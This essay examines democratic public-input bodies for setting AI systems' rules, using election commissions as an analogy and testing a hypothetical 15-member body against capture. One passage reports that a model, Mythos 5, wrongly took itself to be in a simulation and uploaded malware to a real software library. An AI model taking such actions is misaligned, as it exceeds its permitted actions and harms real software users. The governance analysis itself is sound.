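So far, developers have mostly experimented with collecting instructions from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a model that Anthropic trained on principles from the public. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles, but concludes that developers have not meaningfully adopted such methods. When Anthropic wrote its current constitution for Claude, it consulted more than a dozen outside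 reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Another reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, notes in Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) that Anthropic has been open about the document not being a constitution in the legal sense, "flowing from the governed".

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for comparing such schemes by how much power a developer, regulator or other authority has handed to a democratic process. The table describes the levels as they apply to a developer.

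| Level | What the democratic process can do |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the developer decides alone |
| L1 | Give advice when the developer asks, on a question the developer chooses |
| L2 | Write rules that take effect unless the developer uses a veto procedure it fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Write rules that the developer cannot veto, as long as they are feasible |
| L4 | The same, starting automatically on a set trigger, such as the planned release of a new model |
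| L5 | Also decide when and how such processes take place, within a system of checks and balances |

Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's exercise at L1. They put Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for individual posts but at L1 for its policy advice. They warn against moving to a higher level with a bad process, because the authority could bind itself to a poor decision.

They also expect outside organisations to run many of these processes, a role they call "roughly analogous to an election system vendor", and think this separation can help prevent fraud. But a vendor controls only the part of the job it was hired for. In June 2023, for example, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed 1,000 Americans for OpenAI about AI risks. According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI agreed only to join a roundtable and to consider and respond to the findings. At L1, the developer can still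 do what it likes even if the count is honest.

### The argument from elections

The experience of election commissions suggests an argument about how to design such a body:

1. Whoever sponsors a consultation has a stake in the answer, as a government has in an election.
2. Legal separation from the government did not, on its own, predict cleaner elections.
3. Outside checks made up for weak commissions.
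4. A public-input body therefore needs real outside checks as well as a charter.

There are too few public-input bodies to compare statistically, so the conclusion is an inference by analogy. Each step needs testing separately.

### Does the sponsor have a stake?

Developers have a stake, though its size varies with the question. OpenAI reports that its internal reviewers weighed participants' preferences against its safety policy, product changes already under way and practical limits on deployment. Some of this was reasonable, since a person comparing four answers to one prompt can't tell whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. But the reviewers worked for the company that would bear the cost of any change. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy of instructions, so the public has least influence over the rules that override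 the others.

An AI company loses little if people want shorter answers. It could lose revenue if they want its assistant to discourage heavy use, and far more if they want the company to stop training a new model. Only in the last case would the company have a motive like a governing party's fear of losing office. With a superintelligence, the stakes could be higher than in any election, because whoever shaped its instructions might keep power permanently.

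Putting a government in charge of collecting people's instructions for AI does not remove the conflict of interest. A ministry that buys AI for policing, for example, has its own preferred answers. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, argues that policymakers don't really listen to citizens' concerns, and that an open call for comments cannot guarantee a broad sample. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that public cooperatives for computing power would have a similar problem, because the risk of capture would move from investors to whoever writes the rules for sharing that power.

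A sponsor may still have a reason to give up control. Ruling parties have accepted electoral commissions to make a promise believable, and Landemore and Tang describe a similar problem among AI developers and governments. They compare them to hunters who would do best by hunting a stag together, but who each chase a hare if they doubt the others will cooperate. A developer would slow down if it trusted its rivals to do the same. Evaluators who are engaged by the developers and apply the developers' own risk thresholds cannot create that trust. An assembly that no developer controls might, but this is a prediction from game theory that nobody has tested.

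### Would a charter be enough?

Legal independence did not predict clean elections, but troubled countries were the most likely to adopt commissions, so this finding doesn't show that a charter is useless. It does support the claim that a charter is not enough. Studies of AI developers may have the opposite bias, because a company that volunteers to be bound is probably more willing to listen than its rivals. The first charters may therefore look more effective than the same text would be at other companies.

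Governments have found ways around constitutional protections, which suggests that developers will probably find ways around charters they can rewrite themselves. But a company can put at least some things beyond its own control, as Meta did with its irrevocable payments to the Oversight Board's trust. Ovadya and colleagues ask whether any given authority can bind itself, both legally and technically.

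Technical binding raises a problem that elections don't have. A certified election result needs only people to accept it, but a model might not follow the public's instructions even if the public-input body consults honestly and the developer honestly trains on the result. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's think tank, told the Harvard audience that he could not say Claude would follow its constitution 100 per cent of the time. In one case, the model Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library.

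### Who would act on what outsiders find?

The evidence that outside checks made up for weak commissions is mixed. Where they did, somebody still had to act on what a journalist or judge discovered. Listeners to Madagascar's private radio stations could protest and vote, but people who learn that a developer has rigged a consultation can only complain or buy another product, unless a regulator or court has power over the company.

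*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body, separate from any consultation, that would read developers' answers about who controls their AI and say publicly whether the answers hold up. Its members would come from fields such as AI safety, public health and institutional investment. The body is modelled on Sweden's Lagrådet, a council of senior judges who give a public opinion on a proposed law before parliament votes. The council cannot stop the law, but everyone can see when a government proceeds against its advice. Publicity may put less pressure on a developer, whose customers may not care, than on a government that must face voters. The proposed body would also depend on the cooperation of those it judges, since it would dissolve after two years if no developer or fund took part.

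Frazier's plan gives developers a stronger incentive to comply, because a developer that ignored the Council would lose federal contracts. It also gives the government more influence, because the office that vets the briefing material and analyses the submissions is part of the executive, like election officials who work in a ministry. Frazier stresses that the office would not select constitutions, but it could shape what the citizens know and which options look dangerous.

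The election evidence supports the conclusion that a public-input body needs outside checks only if the body starts out weak. Birch and Van Ham found that such checks mattered most where electoral commissions were weak, so a body with real independence might manage with fewer. It seems safe to assume that a new body will start out weak while the developer pays for it and can close it.

### Where the comparison with elections fails

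Election officials work from a legally defined voter roll, but nobody has settled who should instruct an AI system that affects people worldwide, including those who never use it. OpenAI's survey covered English readers in 19 countries, and about a third of the respondents lived in the United States. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that grant recipients had difficulty reaching people across the digital divide, which can skew results.

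Suppose an online survey can reach 60 per cent of a population, and 48 per cent of those people support a rule, compared with 70 per cent of everyone else. The survey would show the rule narrowly losing, although about 57 per cent of the whole population supports it. Surveying more people online would reduce random error but not this bias. Choosing participants by lottery helps only if the organiser draws from a complete list, so whoever keeps the list could skew the result by leaving people out, just as an official who controls a voter roll could.

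A body that collects people's instructions for AI has no settled ballot question either. In a follow-up to its survey, OpenAI asked people to rate six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. They could write in other criteria, but other participants never saw these, so an idea missing from OpenAI's list could not win general support. Internet users had more power over the ICANN ballot in 2000, when they could nominate candidates. Ovadya and colleagues see a similar limit in their hypothetical British citizens' assembly on AI persuasion, where 100 people would deliberate for 60 hours but the organisers would set the initial agenda.

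Turning people's answers into a rule takes much more judgement than counting votes. Two honest people can summarise a thousand comments differently, whereas anyone watching the marble count in The Gambia would have reached the same number. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not take its final proposals back to the participants, so the proposals may not match what people meant.

Rival parties on an electoral commission can watch one another because one side's gain is usually the other's loss. AI developers compete for customers but often want the same rules. If five developers each had a seat, all five might oppose a limit on how engaging their assistants could be. They would watch one another better on the pace of development, where each fears that the others will gain a lead. Consumer groups and unions have different interests from developers, but they seldom have comparable money or access.

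Such a body would also lack adequate court oversight. A national court could enforce a developer's contract or trust deed, but it could not judge whether a consultation was fair unless a law set a standard. The public procedures in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* would supply that standard for a single country, but no court has power over every government and company that an assembly for all humanity would have to bind.

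The hardest difference is that elections recur, while a decision about a superintelligence's goals might not. Many of the teams OpenAI funded found that public opinion changed frequently, even from day to day. Suppose support for an instruction averages 51 per cent over a year but varies daily with a standard deviation of 3 points. A perfectly accurate simple-majority vote on a random day would reject the instruction about 37 per cent of the time. A 60 per cent threshold would make it very unlikely that an instruction passed because of a lucky day, but it would leave the existing instruction in force whenever people were evenly divided, and someone would have to choose that default.

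Losing parties accept election results partly because they can fight if the terms are bad and may win next time. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that collective constitution-making involves a kind of majority rule. A forum post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, explains why majority rule could be more dangerous with a powerful AI. In ordinary politics, nobody can oppress a 49 per cent minority without loss or risk, so a majority that barely cares about an issue won't vote for something that would cause a civil war. If an AI is certain to do what the majority wants, the minority can't deter the majority by threatening to fight. A public-input body for such a system would need limits on what a majority can order, and election rules don't specify who could enforce those limits against the AI.

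One answer is to avoid permanent decisions. Frazier's constitutions would last two years, and Ovadya and colleagues suggest that an authority could bind itself for a fixed period. This helps as long as people can still change the system's instructions when the period ends.

### When the AI helps to run the process

AI systems already do some of this work. OpenAI's Model Spec Ranker, a model, read the company's rules and ranked the same answers that participants had ranked. People agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI notes that the result depends on which model reads the rules, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranker interpreted them. The 80 per cent figure may therefore overstate how well the written rules match people's views.

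OpenAI tested two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher drafted the changes and a model checked them against people's written reasons. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would care about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher cannot read answers from millions of people, so larger consultations will rely more on the automated method. OpenAI acknowledges that a heavily automated process may not have enough legitimacy, because people find the automated parts harder to interpret.

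In Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, one model drafts statements for a group and another predicts how each member would rank them. Members criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it. Ovadya and colleagues judge that people could manipulate the system by misstating their opinions or coordinating their input, and that outsiders cannot easily audit how it weighs people's opinions.

A model that summarises the public's instructions to itself, or to its successor, resembles a ministry that counts the votes on its own future. This comparison is an inference, but it suggests some precautions. The body could publish the raw answers, repeat the summary with models from unrelated developers, and have people check a random sample. If a model had misfiled 5 per cent of the answers, a check of 100 would find at least one error about 99 times in 100. The check would not reveal misleading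 headings if the answers were filed correctly under them.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies two philosophers' tests of legitimate power to government by a superintelligence. John Rawls requires that citizens be able to endorse the basic principles behind the power, and Jürgen Habermas requires that laws come from discussion among free and equal citizens. A governing superintelligence would fail both tests, because people could not follow its reasoning and it would stand outside their discussion. Greater knowledge would not by itself give it authority. By these tests, Yudkowsky's proposal has a legitimacy problem even if the AI correctly works out what people would want.

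Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly rejects turning governance over to AI but supports using it to aggregate citizens' opinions and find common ground, in a statement that thezvi quotes at length in *Being Against Handoverism*. Thezvi is not persuaded that developers have a plan, and accuses their leaders of "speaking about doing something democratic" in the hope that someone will work it out later. Amodei's distinction between AI helping and AI deciding is sensible, but it will be hard to maintain once only an AI can read everything citizens submit.

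### A 15-member body, tested

Suppose a developer sets up a 15-member body to run a yearly public consultation on its assistant's rules. The developer names three members, and consumer, labour and disability groups choose four. National science academies choose three, and a lottery picks five citizens. Each member serves a single five-year term, and three seats fall vacant every year. A majority is eight, so to win a vote the developer needs five members it did not choose. The table examines whether this invented body could be captured in the ways governments have captured commissions, or in some ways specific to consultations.

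| Route | What the developer could do | What the charter could require | Who outside would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding seats | Add ten and fill them, which gives it 13 votes of 25 | Consent of 12 members to any change in size | A court that can enforce the charter |
| Choosing members | Hire the firm that runs the lottery and supply its list | A public statistics office draws the names | An auditor who can see the list |
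| Removing members | Accuse a critic of breaking confidentiality | Published grounds and a hearing before trustees | Trustees whom the developer did not pick |
| Moving powers | Reclassify a disputed rule as a safety matter for its own staff | A list of subjects, with the members deciding doubtful cases | A regulator or large customer |
| Control from within | Have its own engineers recruit participants and run the summaries | Separate staff, and access to every file for any member | Researchers with the raw answers |
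| Cutting the budget | Pay less after an unwelcome result | Three years' money in a trust, topped up yearly | Trustees and a court |
| Setting the question | Leave out rules that would cost it money | A right for 100 of 1,000 participants to add a question | Journalists who notice the gap |
| Ignoring the result | Adopt other rules, or close the body | Published reasons within a fixed time | A regulator, or a government that buys the product |

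The developer's share of seats matters less than how many other members tend to side with it. If three of the other members already did, the developer would need only four new seats to reach 10 of the 19 votes. If it gained control of all new appointments, it would have a majority after two or three yearly rounds. The trust works better because the body would still have at least two years' money if the developer stopped paying after an unwelcome decision.

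Bad faith among the participants may be a smaller danger than bad faith on the body. *Living constitutions* reports a test in which the resulting constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens were malevolent, provided that 75 per cent of the committee's members had good intentions. In a body of 15, that means 12 members, so if the developer's three nominees acted in bad faith, one more compromised member would take the body outside the tested range. A developer could also influence the citizens through the people who brief them, since the lottery protects only how the citizens are selected.

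The charter cannot stop the developer from moving a subject out of the body's reach or closing the body, as Facebook closed its user votes. It can only make these steps visible and slow. Whether the developer would also face consequences depends on the outsiders listed in the last column of the table, and many of them have no power to impose any on AI developers today.

### Which design rules carry over

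Some rules carry over with few changes because they need little from anyone outside the body. Single, staggered terms delay a takeover whatever the subject of the vote. The organisers can count every member a sponsor influences, including those labelled neutral, and can let participants add questions. They can publish the raw answers and show each draft rule to the people it claims to represent. They can also settle a deadlock by drawing lots if the shortlist is balanced. The arithmetic behind staggering is certain, but the case for publishing results rests on examples such as The Gambia, and its value in an AI consultation is an inference.

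Other rules carry over only with an outside enforcer, because the sponsor may later want to break them. These include protected tenure, advance funding, a fixed list of powers and a promise to obey the result. In elections, courts and legislatures enforce such rules, though not reliably. A developer's body would need a trust, a contract, a condition on public purchasing or a statute, and preferably more than one, since a company can get out of a contract more easily than a law. Meta's trust is evidence that funding can survive an unwelcome ruling. The claim that purchasing rules would secure obedience is an inference from developers' interest in government contracts. Any process at L3 or above on Ovadya and colleagues' scale depends on this enforcement to be binding.

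Some electoral safeguards don't carry over at all. Reserving seats for rival parties depends on having rivals of similar strength with opposed interests, and requiring a two-thirds vote in parliament depends on an opposition whose consent the government needs. Most questions about AI have no equivalent. If a single vote fixes a superintelligence's goals, the losers can't hope to win the next one, and staggered terms don't help because the body in office that day decides everything. Elections have given no one any practice with a vote of that kind. The cautious inference is that public-input bodies should first build a record on reversible decisions, and that nobody should treat even a well-drafted charter as permission to make an irreversible one.
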